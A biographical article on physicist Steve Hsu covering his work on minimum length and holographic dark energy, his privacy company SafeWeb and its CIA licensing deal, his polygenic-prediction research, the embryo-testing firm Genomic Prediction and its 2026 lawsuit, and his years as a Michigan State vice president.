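# Steve Hsu: A Career in Physics, Genomics and Artificial Intelligence

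## Physics training, posts at Yale and Oregon, and SafeWeb

Stephen Hsu (born 1966), usually called Steve, is an American theoretical physicist at Michigan State University who has also founded companies in internet privacy, genetic testing and artificial intelligence. His physics deals mainly with cosmology, black holes and quantum theory. Outside physics he is known for research on predicting human traits from DNA, for a company that applies such predictions to IVF embryos, and for eight years as a university vice president. The main dates, drawn in part from TCV's *Steve Hsu*, a biography on the site of an investment firm he advises, are these:

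- 1986: bachelor's degree in physics, California Institute of Technology (Caltech)
- 1991: doctorate, University of California, Berkeley
- 1991–1994: Junior Fellow, Harvard
- 1995–1998: assistant professor, Yale
- 1998–2012: University of Oregon, later as full professor and director of its Institute of Theoretical Science
- 2000: co-founds SafeWeb, which Symantec buys in 2003
- 2012–2020: vice president at Michigan State, where he remains a professor
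- After SafeWeb: founder of Robot Genius (computer security), Genomic Prediction (embryo testing), Othram (forensic DNA) and SuperFocus (AI)
- 2024: becomes an adviser to TCV

### Training and two papers from 2004

Hsu finished at Caltech at 19 and wrote his Berkeley thesis, on particle physics and cosmology, under Lawrence Hall. After Harvard and Yale, he settled at Oregon, where he worked on phase transitions in the early universe, very dense quark matter and black holes. Two short papers from 2004, written while he was visiting Caltech, give a fair idea of his style. In each, Hsu takes a quantity that ordinary quantum theory does not limit and works out how gravity affects it.

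The first concerns the smallest distance anyone could measure. Physicists had long suspected that such a distance exists and that it is about the Planck length, roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres. The usual argument has two ingredients. By the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, pinning a particle down to a size r takes an energy of at least about 1/r, in units where the constants of nature equal one. Gravity then limits how much energy fits in a small space: according to the hoop conjecture, due to the physicist Kip Thorne, an energy E squeezed into a ball smaller than about E collapses into a black hole. The size of any probe therefore has to exceed both quantities:

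r ≳ max(1/E, E)

The smallest r this allows is one Planck length, at E = 1. Adding more energy only makes a bigger black hole.

In *Minimum Length from Quantum Mechanics and Classical General Relativity*, Calmet, Graesser and Hsu considered interferometers, which this argument does not cover. An interferometer splits a beam of light, sends the halves down two arms and recombines them. It can detect changes in arm length far smaller than any of its parts. LIGO, the gravitational-wave detector, works this way. The precision improves with the number of photons and the number of times the light bounces. It therefore seems that an experimenter could measure changes smaller than the Planck length by running the interferometer for long enough.

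To show why this fails, they consider measuring the position of an object of mass M twice, a time t apart. The first measurement disturbs the object's momentum and therefore its second position, so at least one of the two readings is uncertain by about √(t/M), which is called the standard quantum limit. A heavier apparatus reduces the uncertainty, but an apparatus of mass M must have a size R greater than M or it will collapse into a black hole. R also cannot exceed t, because light from any more distant part would arrive too late to affect the result. Therefore t > R > M, so t/M is greater than one and the uncertainty is greater than one Planck length.

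Those steps don't involve mirrors or lasers, so the three physicists call the limit device-independent. In a follow-up, *Minimum Length from First Principles*, they say they assume only causality, the uncertainty principle and the hoop conjecture.

Experimenters have ways to beat the standard quantum limit. Calmet and colleagues reply that these mostly measure a displacement, or how far something has moved, and that displacements could be arbitrarily small even if positions came in discrete steps. Detecting the steps would take two separate position measurements, and the bound applies to those. The result, which holds only up to numerical factors of order one, is that no experiment obeying the three assumptions could rule out a grain of about the Planck size. This is a narrower claim than that space is made of pixels. They call the result strong evidence that a minimum length exists, which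 seems generous because a structure nobody could detect might still be there.

The second paper is about dark energy, which is whatever is making the expansion of the universe speed up. The simplest candidate is the energy of empty space, but quantum theory gives a figure for it that is far too large. Adding up the zero-point energy of every possible vibration up to some maximum energy M gives a density of about M⁴. Manoharan (2025) restates the problem in *Entropy Bounds and Holographic Dark Energy*, noting that if M is the Planck energy, matching observation requires fine-tuning of the order of 10¹²⁰.

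In 1999 the physicists Cohen, Kaplan and Nelson had proposed leaving out of the sum any states with so much energy that the region containing them would already be a black hole. A region of size L can then hold an energy of at most about L, and dividing by the volume L³ gives a maximum density of about L⁻². If L is the size of the observable universe, this density is about 10⁻¹⁰ eV⁴ (electronvolts to the fourth power, a unit of energy density), close to what astronomers observe. Physicists call this kind of reasoning holographic because it grew out of the idea that a region's surface area, not its volume, limits how much information it can hold.

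However, Hsu pointed out in *Entropy Bounds and Dark Energy* that L changes. The observable universe used to be smaller, and regions too far apart for light to have crossed between them could not have influenced each other, so the relevant L at any moment is the horizon size at that time. While matter dominated the universe, the horizon grew as the 3/2 power of the scale factor R, which measures how much space has stretched. An energy density proportional to L⁻² therefore falls as R⁻³, the same rate at which ordinary matter thins out.

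Cosmologists express this through the equation of state w, the ratio of pressure to energy density. A constant vacuum energy has w = −1, matter has w = 0, and acceleration needs w below −1/3. Hsu's calculation gave w = 0. Data from the WMAP satellite required w to be below −0.78, at 95 percent confidence, over a period in which space stretched about a thousandfold. Hsu's holographic energy would have thinned by a factor of a billion over that period, so his estimate matches the amount of energy today but not how it changed over time.

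Hsu claimed only that this ruled out a simple link between holography and dark energy, not holography itself. He suggested that the holographic energy might instead be dark matter, since it dilutes as dark matter would. He also applied the L⁻² rule to the solar system, where a smaller L means more vacuum energy and a stronger repulsive force, and found that planetary motion excludes it by more than ten orders of magnitude.

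Later physicists treated the result as a problem to get around. In *Zero Cosmological Constant and Nonzero Dark Energy from Holographic Principle*, Lee (2010) credits Hsu with showing that holographic dark energy of this type behaves like matter. *The Holographic dark energy reexamined* describes the usual repair, which is to set L to the event horizon, the distance beyond which light sent out now will never reach us. This gives acceleration, but Manoharan objects that it also assumes acceleration, since such a horizon exists only in a universe whose expansion speeds up. Physicists are still working on variants, including those in *Impact of the Infrared Cutoff on Structure Formation* (2026).

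Manoharan is just as critical of the original criticism, which he calls circular. He argues that the critics put an energy density tied to the expansion rate back into the standard equations, found that matter then follows the same rate, and concluded that dark energy must behave like matter. The same logic, applied to an era when matter dominated and radiation came second, would "prove" that matter behaves like radiation. Hsu's arithmetic is correct for a matter-dominated universe if the estimate applies at every moment. Manoharan's better objection is to that condition. Cohen, Kaplan and Nelson used today's horizon to set an upper limit on the vacuum energy, and never offered a formula for dark energy over time. If he is right, Hsu refuted a stronger claim than theirs, though a theory of evolving dark energy would need that stronger claim.

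### SafeWeb's anonymizing proxy

In April 2000, on leave from Oregon, Hsu founded SafeWeb in the San Francisco Bay Area with Jon Chun and James Hormuzdiar, who had written a physics paper with him. Hsu was chief executive and Chun was president. That October they launched a free, ad-supported service that let people browse the web without being identified or blocked.

SafeWeb's service was an anonymizing proxy, a server that fetches web pages for users so that sites can't identify them and censors can't see which pages they request. The fullest account of how it worked comes from Martin, a Boston University computer scientist, and Schulman, a software consultant, who found ways to defeat its anonymity. Their 2002 paper, *Deanonymizing Users of the SafeWeb Anonymizing Service*, examines each part of the design.

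A user typed the address of the page they wanted into a form on SafeWeb's site. The form turned it into a longer address that began with SafeWeb's name and ended with the real destination. The browser opened an encrypted connection to SafeWeb, so anyone monitoring the connection could tell only that the user was visiting SafeWeb. SafeWeb fetched the page, so the destination's records showed a visit from SafeWeb.

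The next step, rewriting the page before passing it on, was the hard part. A web page contains addresses for images, links and frames, and a browser will contact any of them directly, revealing the user's own internet address. SafeWeb had to change every one to lead back through its own server. It also had to rewrite any JavaScript, the programming language that runs inside web pages, because a script can send the browser to a new address. Where a script contained a command to open another site, SafeWeb replaced it with one that first converted the address into SafeWeb's form.

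Websites use small files called cookies to recognise returning visitors. SafeWeb combined the cookies from all the sites a user visited into one "master cookie" under its own name, and passed each site only the part that belonged to it.

By October 2001 SafeWeb was serving more than 3 million page views a day. The abstract of a July 2001 talk, which Hsu (2012) reproduced in his blog post *Back in the day*, gives a roughly consistent figure of about 100 million uses a month by hundreds of thousands of people.

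### Triangle Boy

Saudi Arabia blocked SafeWeb in November 2000, and China tried to block it the following spring. A proxy with one well-known address is easy to block, so SafeWeb responded with Triangle Boy, a free program that volunteers could run on their own computers.

Gunn (2001), in *Triangle Boy*, explains that a user in a country such as China looks up a volunteer's address and sends a request to the volunteer's computer, which forwards it to SafeWeb. SafeWeb fetches the page and sends it straight back to the user, labelled with the volunteer's address as the sender, a technique known as spoofing. The censor sees traffic between the user and an ordinary home computer. Because the volunteer's machine handles only the small outgoing requests and not the pages themselves, it can serve many people.

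Volunteers could not read what they forwarded, because the user and SafeWeb exchanged encryption keys. The Register's *US company defeats Brit RIP Act* (2001) adds that digital certificates warned users of machines that a censor had set up to pose as volunteers.

The scheme depended on having many volunteers. A censor can block two dozen proxies in an afternoon, but 20,000 home computers are much harder to block, and Hsu told Gunn that tens of thousands of people might be running the program within six months. How many ever did is unclear; a pilot project with Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, used 12 dedicated machines. A censor could also look up volunteers just as a user could. In September 2001 the filtering company 8e6 Technologies said that it could intercept and block Triangle Boy, according to eWeek's *Anonymous Surfing Service Gets Eighty-Sixed* (2001). Martin and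 Schulman also point out that SafeWeb's certificate always travelled unencrypted at the start of a connection, so a firewall could look for the certificate instead of checking addresses.

### The agreement with In-Q-Tel

Triangle Boy also interested the Central Intelligence Agency. Hsu told the Wall Street Journal's reporter that he had approached the agency in the summer of 2000, thinking it might want to get Voice of America into countries that blocked it. According to King (2001), in *Small Start-Up Helps the CIA To Mask Its Moves on the Web*, the agency instead wanted to read websites without their owners knowing who was looking. It asked for a version with its own stronger encryption, open only to its employees and contacts. Outsiders worried that the software could also hide the origin of cyberattacks, but intelligence officials denied any such plan.

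In-Q-Tel (2001), the venture fund that the CIA finances, described its deal with SafeWeb as a "pure licensing agreement" signed on 30 November 2000. SafeWeb would build a product to In-Q-Tel's specifications and deliver it in two phases. In-Q-Tel got no shares, board seat or transfer of technology, but it did get warrants, which are rights to acquire shares later. This fits King's report that In-Q-Tel had "rights to an equity stake" if SafeWeb went public. King adds that neither side would disclose the finances. Accounts of the amount involved differ by a factor of thirty.

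LinuxSecurity's *safewebs triangle boy enters cia civil service*, repeated from another trade publication, says that SafeWeb received a $30 million investment and that the CIA contracted to use Triangle Boy for about $1 million. The $30 million figure is almost certainly a misreading of In-Q-Tel's annual budget. Smith, in *CIA-backed venture eyes anonymity software*, summarises another report of the deal as about $1 million out of that $30 million budget. InternetNews' *Wanted* gives the same budget for the whole fund, so a $30 million investment in SafeWeb would have used a year's money. Metroactive also lists the investment at $1 million.

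SafeWeb sold a licence for about $1 million and gave In-Q-Tel an option on future shares. The $1 million figure comes from press reports, as In-Q-Tel's announcement gives no price. Reports also disagree on what the money was for. Pinsent Masons' *web site funded by cia to combat chinese censorship* reports that it paid for servers and bandwidth to support Triangle Boy, which is hard to reconcile with a contract for custom software.

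The deal was awkward for a privacy company, and Hsu expected to lose what he called "the 5% of our most paranoid customers". He also saw the deal as an endorsement. He told King, "If our technology can satisfy them, it can satisfy just about anyone." Chun later said much the same about the CIA's review process.

### What Martin and Schulman found

Some of the suspicious customers were right to worry, though the problem had nothing to do with the CIA. In February 2002 Martin and Schulman released a paper showing that a hostile website could unmask SafeWeb's users. It had taken them three or four days to work out how.

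They trace the trouble to SafeWeb's promises. It promised to get past censors and hide users from the sites they visited, while keeping pages looking and working as normal. It also promised a quick, simple service with nothing to install. Keeping pages normal meant letting the sites' JavaScript run in the user's browser. But JavaScript can assemble new instructions while it is running, so a filter that inspects the code beforehand cannot catch everything it will do. SafeWeb's filter removed what it recognised as dangerous and let the rest through. A stricter setting, called "paranoid", removed more, but the attacks still worked. The most direct remedy was a component on the user's own machine that blocked all connections except those to SafeWeb, but this would have broken the promise that users would not have to install anything.

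An attacker who lured a user to a page containing hostile code could obtain the user's real internet address, which SafeWeb existed to hide. The attacker could also obtain the master cookie, which amounted to a partial list of the sites the user had visited, with any identifying numbers those sites had assigned, and could receive a copy of every page the user opened for the rest of the session. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's data, but this protection failed because every page appeared to come from SafeWeb. SafeWeb users could therefore end up more exposed than people who didn't use it. This was embarrassing for an office worker dodging a filter, but citizens of countries such as China and Saudi Arabia had the most to fear, because their governments controlled the firewalls and could have planted the code themselves.

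Martin and Schulman say SafeWeb knew of the problem by May 2001, when critics were posting about it online and Chun was answering that the paranoid setting dealt with it. In October 2001 SafeWeb was still telling users in its FAQ that claims about the dangers of JavaScript were false. That month Martin and Schulman privately reported their first findings to the company, which acknowledged weaknesses of that kind and said it would investigate. It did not acknowledge them publicly until February 2002.

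SafeWeb saw a draft of the paper in January 2002 and replied that the consumer service had closed, that it would try to fix the flaws if the service ever reopened, and that it had no evidence of widespread attacks. But it would have had little chance of noticing them, because they took place in users' browsers and never touched its servers. The technology was still in use, as SafeWeb had licensed it to another firm, PrivaSec. All the attacks still worked on PrivaSec's trial version when Martin and Schulman finished writing. After the paper appeared, SafeWeb sent PrivaSec modified code that let the service run with JavaScript switched off.

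Chun was chief executive by then, according to *SafeWeb's Holes Contradict Claims* (McCullagh, 2002). The change was recent, as the record of a hearing on 18 January 2002 by the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) still lists Hsu as chairman and chief executive. Hsu therefore ran the company during the months of 2001 when it knew of the flaws and publicly denied them, although the recorded denials are from Chun and the company.

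### Closure and sale

SafeWeb had shut the free service in November 2001 because, it said, bandwidth was expensive and advertising had dried up in the downturn. In December it said it might bring the service back, perhaps by subscription, but by then it was concentrating on selling security equipment to businesses.

The new product, an appliance called Tsunami, let a company's staff and partners reach its internal systems from outside over an encrypted link, known as a virtual private network (VPN). It adapted the proxy that had earlier helped employees get out past company firewalls. The established kind of VPN, IPsec, needs special software on every user's machine. Tsunami used SSL, the encryption already built into web browsers, so people could log in through a browser. Its selling point was that users didn't have to install anything, the same requirement that had badly damaged anonymity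 in the earlier product.

In October 2003 the security company Symantec agreed to buy SafeWeb for $26 million in cash (Fisher, 2003, *Symantec Acquires SSL VPN Vendor*). Symantec, which already sold firewall and VPN appliances, wanted SafeWeb's browser-based VPN. A company representative told InternetNews that any VPN vendor would want to offer both IPsec and SSL (*Symantec Purchases SafeWeb*). Symantec planned to sell SafeWeb's technology on its own in early 2004 and then build it into its main security appliance. The price was at the low end for the field. TechNewsWorld's *Symantec Acquires SafeWeb for SSL-VPN Technology* compares it with the $25 million that F5 had paid for uRoam that July and the $265 million that NetScreen had just paid for Neoteris, another maker of SSL VPNs. Hsu later founded a second computer-security company, Robot Genius, before his business interests moved to genetics.

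## Genomics research and the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction

Hsu moved into genetics in the spring of 2010, while still at Oregon, when he visited BGI (formerly the Beijing Genomics Institute), a genome-sequencing company in Shenzhen. BGI had a new unit for the genetics of intelligence, led by Zhao Bowen, a teenager who had left school to work there. Zhao had first planned to collect blood from high-achieving pupils at local schools, but parents refused. According to the Wall Street Journal's *A Genetic Code for Genius?* (2013), he and Hsu then joined other colleagues to start what became the Cognitive Genomics project, which used saliva instead of blood and recruited mostly abroad. BGI and the Shenzhen government split the cost. The Center for Genetics and Society, a critic of such work, pointed out that Hsu had conceived the project, though reporters tended to call it Chinese.

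### The BGI project

The aim was to find DNA variants that affect intelligence. In comments on a 2013 *Nature News* report, Hsu said he was drawn to the unsolved scientific question of how a genetic code only gigabits long produces the human brain.

Almost everyone in the sample was academically exceptional. Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist at King's College London, supplied DNA from about 1,600 people who had joined the American Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth as children. About 500 other volunteers qualified through BGI's website with very high scores on university entrance tests or success in contests such as the Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers planned to compare these people with several thousand drawn at random. A genetic variant that slightly raises intelligence should be more common among very high scorers, and the higher their scores, the fewer people are needed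 to detect the difference. Hsu told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Stephen Hsu on Cognitive Genomics*, that outliers gave more statistical power per dollar, which mattered when sequencing 2,000 people cost millions.

Daniel MacArthur, a geneticist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told *Nature News* that anyone expecting much useful data from the study was "almost certainly wrong", because it was too small for so complex a trait. Hsu partly agreed and expected only a few firm hits, adding, "We may get zero!" Geneticists studying height had found nothing reliable until their samples passed about 10,000 people.

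In February 2013 Zhao promised data within three months, but no list of intelligence genes seems to have followed. BGI had bought the sequencing firm Complete Genomics over the opposition of Illumina, whose machines the project used. A reply from the project, quoted in the forum thread *Have any of their participants, on LW or elsewhere, received their data?*, mentions "collateral impact" from this dispute. The group's more lasting products were tools. *Second-generation PLINK* (Chang, Chow and colleagues, 2015) describes how several members rewrote a standard program for handling genetic data. Hsu did not work on the rewrite, but he helped develop the statistical method behind most of his later results.

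### From SNPs to a polygenic score

That method starts from single-nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs (pronounced "snips"): positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one DNA letter. Everyone has two copies of each chromosome (the sex chromosomes aside), so a person carries zero, one or two copies of the rarer letter at each SNP. A polygenic score multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

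score = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + xₚβₚ

Here x is the number of copies, β is the weight and p is the number of SNPs. Suppose three SNPs affect height, with weights of +0.5, −0.2 and +0.3 cm per copy. An embryo with 2, 1 and 0 copies scores 1.0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8 cm. Its sibling, with 0, 1 and 2 copies, scores 0 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 cm. Other things being equal, the first should be 0.4 cm taller as an adult.

Finding the weights is the hard part. A study may have more SNPs than people, and ordinary regression then has infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly but fail to predict new data. The usual approach, a genome-wide association study, tests each SNP separately and keeps only those that pass a very strict significance threshold. This avoids most false positives but discards thousands of SNPs with real but tiny effects.

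Hsu's group used the lasso, a regression method that considers all the candidate SNPs together and sets most weights to zero. It chooses the weights that minimise

½ ‖y − Xβ‖² + nλ (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|)

The first term measures how far the predictions Xβ are from the actual traits y of the n people in the study. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. If the SNPs were uncorrelated and on a common scale, this penalty would move each ordinary weight towards zero by λ and set any weight smaller than λ to zero. With λ at 0.25, the toy weights above would become +0.25, 0 and +0.05. Researchers try many values of λ and keep the one that predicts best in people they left out of the fitting.

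Engineers had already worked out when this succeeds, in a body of theory called compressed sensing. *Applying compressed sensing to genome-wide association studies* (Vattikuti, Lee and colleagues, 2014), which Hsu co-wrote, brought that theory to genetics. The method appeals to a physicist because it has a phase transition. Below a critical sample size the lasso recovers little, and above it the right SNPs appear quickly. For a trait whose variation is about half genetic, Hsu's group put the critical size at roughly 30 people for every relevant SNP, so a trait shaped by 10,000 SNPs needs about 300,000 people. Taken at face value, the same rule means that MacArthur was right about BGI's sample, because its 2,200 volunteers could have resolved a trait with only about 70 relevant variants, or perhaps 700 if each extreme scorer was worth ten ordinary people, as Hsu thought.

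### Height

In July 2017 UK Biobank, a British medical research database, released genetic data on almost 500,000 people. Two months later Lello, Avery and colleagues (2017), with Hsu as senior author, posted *Accurate Genomic Prediction Of Human Height*, which described a predictor built from the data. They took about 457,000 white participants and held back groups of 5,000 for testing. They picked the 100,000 most promising of some 646,000 SNPs, then used the lasso to select about 20,000 of those for the predictor. Predicted and actual height had a correlation of 0.64 in the people held back, and the researchers reported that most of them were within about 3 cm of their predicted height.

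The 3 cm figure looks optimistic. With a correlation of 0.64, the standard deviation of the prediction error is √(1 − 0.64²), or 77 percent, of the standard deviation of height. Height has a standard deviation of roughly 6.5 cm within one sex, so the typical error should be nearer 5 cm, and fewer than half of people would be within 3 cm of their predicted height.

The correlation was an advance on earlier work, which had reached about 0.5 using part of the same database. In an American sample the correlation fell to 0.54, partly because the two datasets had fewer SNPs in common. The journal version, *Accurate Genomic Prediction of Human Height* (2018), reports that the predictors explain about 40 percent of the variation in height, 20 percent in heel bone density and 9 percent in years of education.

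"Our predictor actually captures almost all the heritability that we could expect to find," Hsu said of the height predictor in Genes to Genomes' *From sequence to centimeters*. He was close to right for common SNPs. A later study of 5.4 million people, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, traced nearly all of the common-SNP contribution, which is 40 to 50 percent of the variation in height, to 12,111 SNPs. But the predictor misses much of the inherited variation. Twin and sibling studies put the full genetic share at 70 to 80 percent, according to *A fast and scalable framework for large-scale and ultrahigh-dimensional sparse regression*, in which another group applied the lasso to the same data.

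Hsu also predicted that most traits could follow in as little as five years, which was too hopeful. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (Raben, Lello and colleagues, 2021), a review Hsu co-wrote three years after the journal paper, reported correlations of 0.27 for education and 0.3 to 0.4 for cognitive ability, and now gave a timescale of "the next decade". Hsu blames a shortage of data. Hundreds of thousands of people have had their height measured, but far fewer have taken a good cognitive test.

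### Disease risk and the sibling test

The same group then studied disease risk in *Genomic Prediction of 16 Complex Disease Risks* (Lello, Raben and colleagues, 2019). They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Their predictors' AUCs ranged from 0.58 for breast cancer and melanoma to 0.71 for hypothyroidism, though the hypothyroidism figure dropped to 0.63 in an American dataset.

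Those results are weak for telling any two people apart. Hsu and his colleagues argue that the scores are useful at the extremes, where people in the top 1 percent had three to eight times the typical risk for some diseases. A woman in the top few percent for breast cancer has roughly a one-in-three chance of developing it, which is high enough under American guidelines to justify starting mammograms a decade early.

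Choosing between embryos is harder than distinguishing between strangers, because embryos from one couple are siblings. A score trained on strangers can pick up environmental effects as well as biological ones. If people in northern England get more of some disease because of local conditions, SNPs common in northern families will look harmful. Parents' genes can also affect how they raise their children, which makes the effects of upbringing look like effects of the child's own SNPs. Siblings share their ancestry and most of their upbringing, so neither effect helps to tell them apart, and only the score's remaining predictive power is useful to an IVF patient.

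In *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* (2020), Lello, Raben and Hsu tested how much predictive power remains when the scores are used to compare siblings, using tens of thousands of siblings from the UK Biobank. When only one sibling had a disease, that sibling had the higher score, usually 55 to 65 percent of the time. The scores did only slightly better with pairs of strangers, at 64.5 percent against 62.7 for siblings for hypertension, and 69.9 against 65.8 for hypothyroidism. For height, the score picked the taller sibling about 80 percent of the time when the two differed by at least two inches in male-equivalent height. This is good evidence that the scores capture real genetic effects.

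More strikingly, they report that the scores identify the sick sibling 70 to 90 percent of the time when one sibling is in the top few percent for risk and the other is in the normal range. The hypothyroidism results support this, with the sick sibling identified in 89 percent of 109 pairs. The abstract also names breast cancer, but there were only 11 such pairs, and the group's predictor got about six right. For coronary artery disease, it was right for 42 percent of 48 pairs, which is worse than guessing, although another team's predictor was right for 82 percent of a similar set. All these tests also used pairs in which exactly one sibling fell ill, whereas parents choosing an embryo don't know that either will.

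### Genomic Prediction

By then Hsu had a company that sold such predictions. He, Laurent Tellier and others founded Genomic Prediction in New Jersey in 2017. Tellier, a colleague from the BGI project and a co-author of the height paper, was the first chief executive. Hsu has been a shareholder and board member, and Lello, the lead author on the height, disease and sibling papers, became an employee. The scientists declare these interests in their review. In WHYY's *Startup offers genetic testing that promises to predict healthiest embryo*, Hsu said that embryo selection was one of the most obvious uses of the techniques once his group saw how powerful they were.

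The company sells its tests under the name LifeView. PGT-A, which many other laboratories also offer, checks for a wrong number of chromosomes, a common cause of miscarriage and of conditions such as Down syndrome. PGT-P, a name the company says it coined, gives polygenic scores. For either test, a clinic grows the embryo for five to nine days until it is a hollow ball of cells called a blastocyst, then removes a few cells from the outer layer. The embryo is kept frozen while the laboratory reads the DNA from those cells. For PGT-P, the laboratory reads it at hundreds of thousands of positions. The patients then get a report on each embryo and decide with their doctor which to transfer.

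When PGT-P launched in 2019, its report covered 11 diseases, including diabetes, heart attack and several cancers, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *‘It raises all kind of questions about eugenics’* (2019). Screenshot's *Genomic Predictions’ DNA test for embryos claims to predict disease* adds that the report would also warn parents if a child was likely to be among the shortest 2 percent or the lowest 2 percent in intelligence. In 2013, when the magazine VICE said that the BGI project would let Chinese parents breed cleverer children, Hsu replied, "That's nuts." A few months later he told Muehlhauser he was confident that selection for intelligence would become possible, so his objection can't have been to the science.

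### How much selection can gain

The published correlations allow a rough estimate. Siblings' scores vary less than strangers' do, by a factor of about √2. The best of n embryos should therefore beat the average one by

gain ≈ eₙ × r × σ / √2

where r is the correlation between score and trait, σ is the trait's standard deviation and eₙ is how far the highest of n random draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations. The table uses 0.64 and 6.5 cm for height, and 0.35 and 15 points for IQ.

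| Embryos | eₙ | Height gain | IQ gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 cm | 2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.4 cm | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.5 cm | 6 points |

Going from five embryos to ten adds little, and many patients have fewer than five that are fit to transfer. The figures in the IQ column are probably too high, because upbringing and family background inflate r more for cognitive traits than for height. All the figures are averages, and any one child could be well above or below them.

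Companies can make the same calculation look more impressive. Nucleus Genomics, a New York firm that partnered with Genomic Prediction in 2025, has a model that projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, the gain over an average embryo is about seven points. Even this gain requires a correlation of about 0.44, which is above the range that Hsu's group reported.

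Screening for disease is different, because parents mainly want to avoid an embryo with an unusually high risk. If one embryo has a one-in-three risk of breast cancer and its sister has the ordinary risk of about one in eight, choosing the sister has a large benefit, but most couples will have no embryo with such a high risk.

### Objections and replies

Professional organisations have called the selling of smarter and healthier children "premature and reckless", partly because the gains are small, according to Porneso's summary in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026). Porneso, who works on genetic models at the University of Oslo, says that scientists are divided. BioEdge's *Predicting an embryo's future with 'polygenic risk scores' is 'unproven' and 'unethical'* (2025) reports on a critical article in the *European Journal of Human Genetics*, according to which there is no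 evidence that the scores can predict disease in children not yet born. Direct evidence would take decades to gather, because the diseases mostly strike in middle age. The sibling study is the nearest substitute, and it supports a modest version of the company's claims.

Raben and colleagues reply that clinics have to choose between embryos anyway, and used to do so on little more than appearance. They note that doctors also attacked IVF in the 1970s. Their best example is families with a history of breast cancer. Most such families don't carry the BRCA mutations, so single-gene tests don't help them, but a polygenic score might.

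Hsu and his co-authors concede that the scores are less accurate for patients of African or East Asian descent, and call it "an urgent priority" to fix this with more diverse data. Most of the SNPs in a score have no effect themselves but sit near DNA that does. Which SNPs are inherited with which causal variants differs between populations, so a score trained on Europeans becomes less accurate with genetic distance from them.

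The charge of eugenics dates back to Hsu's involvement with BGI, and his statements on race and intelligence, which led to protests in 2020, added to it. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, applies the term to a company that lets parents pick the embryo they find most acceptable genetically. Hsu has argued since 2013 that each society should decide for itself, for example by democratic vote, and Tellier presents the tests as a matter of "reproductive autonomy". This autonomy distinguishes the tests from the compulsory programmes of the last century, but it doesn't address what happens if only the wealthy can choose. The 2021 review is blunter about this than many critics. It states that the rich will benefit first and that, unless countries eventually offer genetic engineering through public healthcare, the result would be inequality "never before experienced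 in human history".

Some competitors have moved further towards choosing traits. Orchid Health reports only health risks, but Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, according to Michigan Public (2026), and Nucleus adds eye colour, baldness and left-handedness.

### The PGT-A lawsuit and Tellier's return

The company's main legal trouble concerns its more conventional test, PGT-A. On 19 March 2026 three women from Ohio, Florida and Pennsylvania filed a proposed class action in federal court in New Jersey on behalf of everyone in the United States who had bought the test from Genomic Prediction. They had each paid between about $3,600 and $9,000. According to ClassAction.org's summary of the complaint, *PGT-A Lawsuit Claims ‘Experimental,’ ‘Unproven’ Genetic Testing Falsely Touted as Accurate* (2026), they allege that the company advertised 98 to 99 percent accuracy while knowing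 that the true figure was much lower, and that the test doesn't improve IVF results. They cite research putting false positives as high as 55 percent. They also argue that the sampled cells come from the embryo's outer layer, which goes on to form the placenta, and may not match the cells that become the child.

One plaintiff, Maureen Ewing, destroyed embryos that the test had marked as abnormal. "It's crushing to think of what could have happened," she said, quoted in The Independent's *Patients misled by genetic-testing companies and discarded healthy IVF embryos, lawsuits claim* (2026). A spokesperson said Genomic Prediction stands by "the integrity of our work" and could not comment further on an active case.

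No court has ruled on these allegations. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine also regarded the value of routine PGT-A as unproven in 2024, according to *PGT-A IVF Testing Lawsuits*. Judges have reached different decisions in similar suits against other companies. An Illinois judge let one proceed in February 2026, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Says Case Alleging Misrepresentations About Genetic Testing Can Move Forward* (2026), while a Colorado judge dismissed another that summer because the women lacked standing to sue.

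Tellier returned as chief executive on 14 April 2026, less than four weeks after the filing. Kelly Ketterson was chief executive when Genomic Prediction appointed Santiago Munné, a pioneer of embryo testing, as chief scientific officer. The company's announcement, *Laurent C.A. Melchior Tellier Returns to Original Role as CEO* (2026), gives no reason for the change and lists Hsu as a fellow co-founder and director.

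### Othram

Hsu also co-founded Othram, a Texas company that uses SNPs to identify people from crime-scene DNA and unidentified remains. A standard police profile covers about 20 places in the genome and works only if the person, or a very close relative, is already in a police database. Othram reads many thousands of SNPs, often from old and damaged samples. Investigators can use these to find distant cousins in genealogy databases, then trace the family tree to identify the person.

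## Vice president at Michigan State and the 2020 resignation

Hsu was still advising BGI when he left Oregon for an administrative post at Michigan State. The university's trustees approved him as vice president for research and graduate studies on 23 July 2012, and he started on 20 August.

According to a Lansing State Journal profile, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the vice president sets the direction of the university's research, distributes millions of dollars in internal grants, makes sure researchers follow legal and ethical rules, and leads efforts to commercialise their work. Hsu also took part in hiring, promotion and tenure decisions, well over 1,000 by his own count.

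He had little experience of such work. He had run Oregon's Institute of Theoretical Science for a year on a budget of just under $74,000, whereas Michigan State spent more than $400 million on research in 2010. Michigan State's president, Lou Anna Simon, explained the choice in the university's *Stephen Hsu named new MSU research vice president*. She said federal research money was shrinking and pointed to his record as both a scientist and a Silicon Valley founder.

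By June 2020 Hsu's title was senior vice president for research and innovation. The title had changed so recently that his opponents still used the old one. They objected partly to his influence over graduate study.

Hsu's main evidence for his success in office is that annual research spending rose from roughly $500 million to about $700 million. The starting figure is plausible given the 2010 total, but he cited no official accounts for either number, and the university gave none when it announced his departure. If he is right, spending grew by 40 percent in eight years, or about a quarter after inflation. A vice president can take credit for only part of that, since much of the money comes from grants that professors win.

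### The critics of 2012 and 2013

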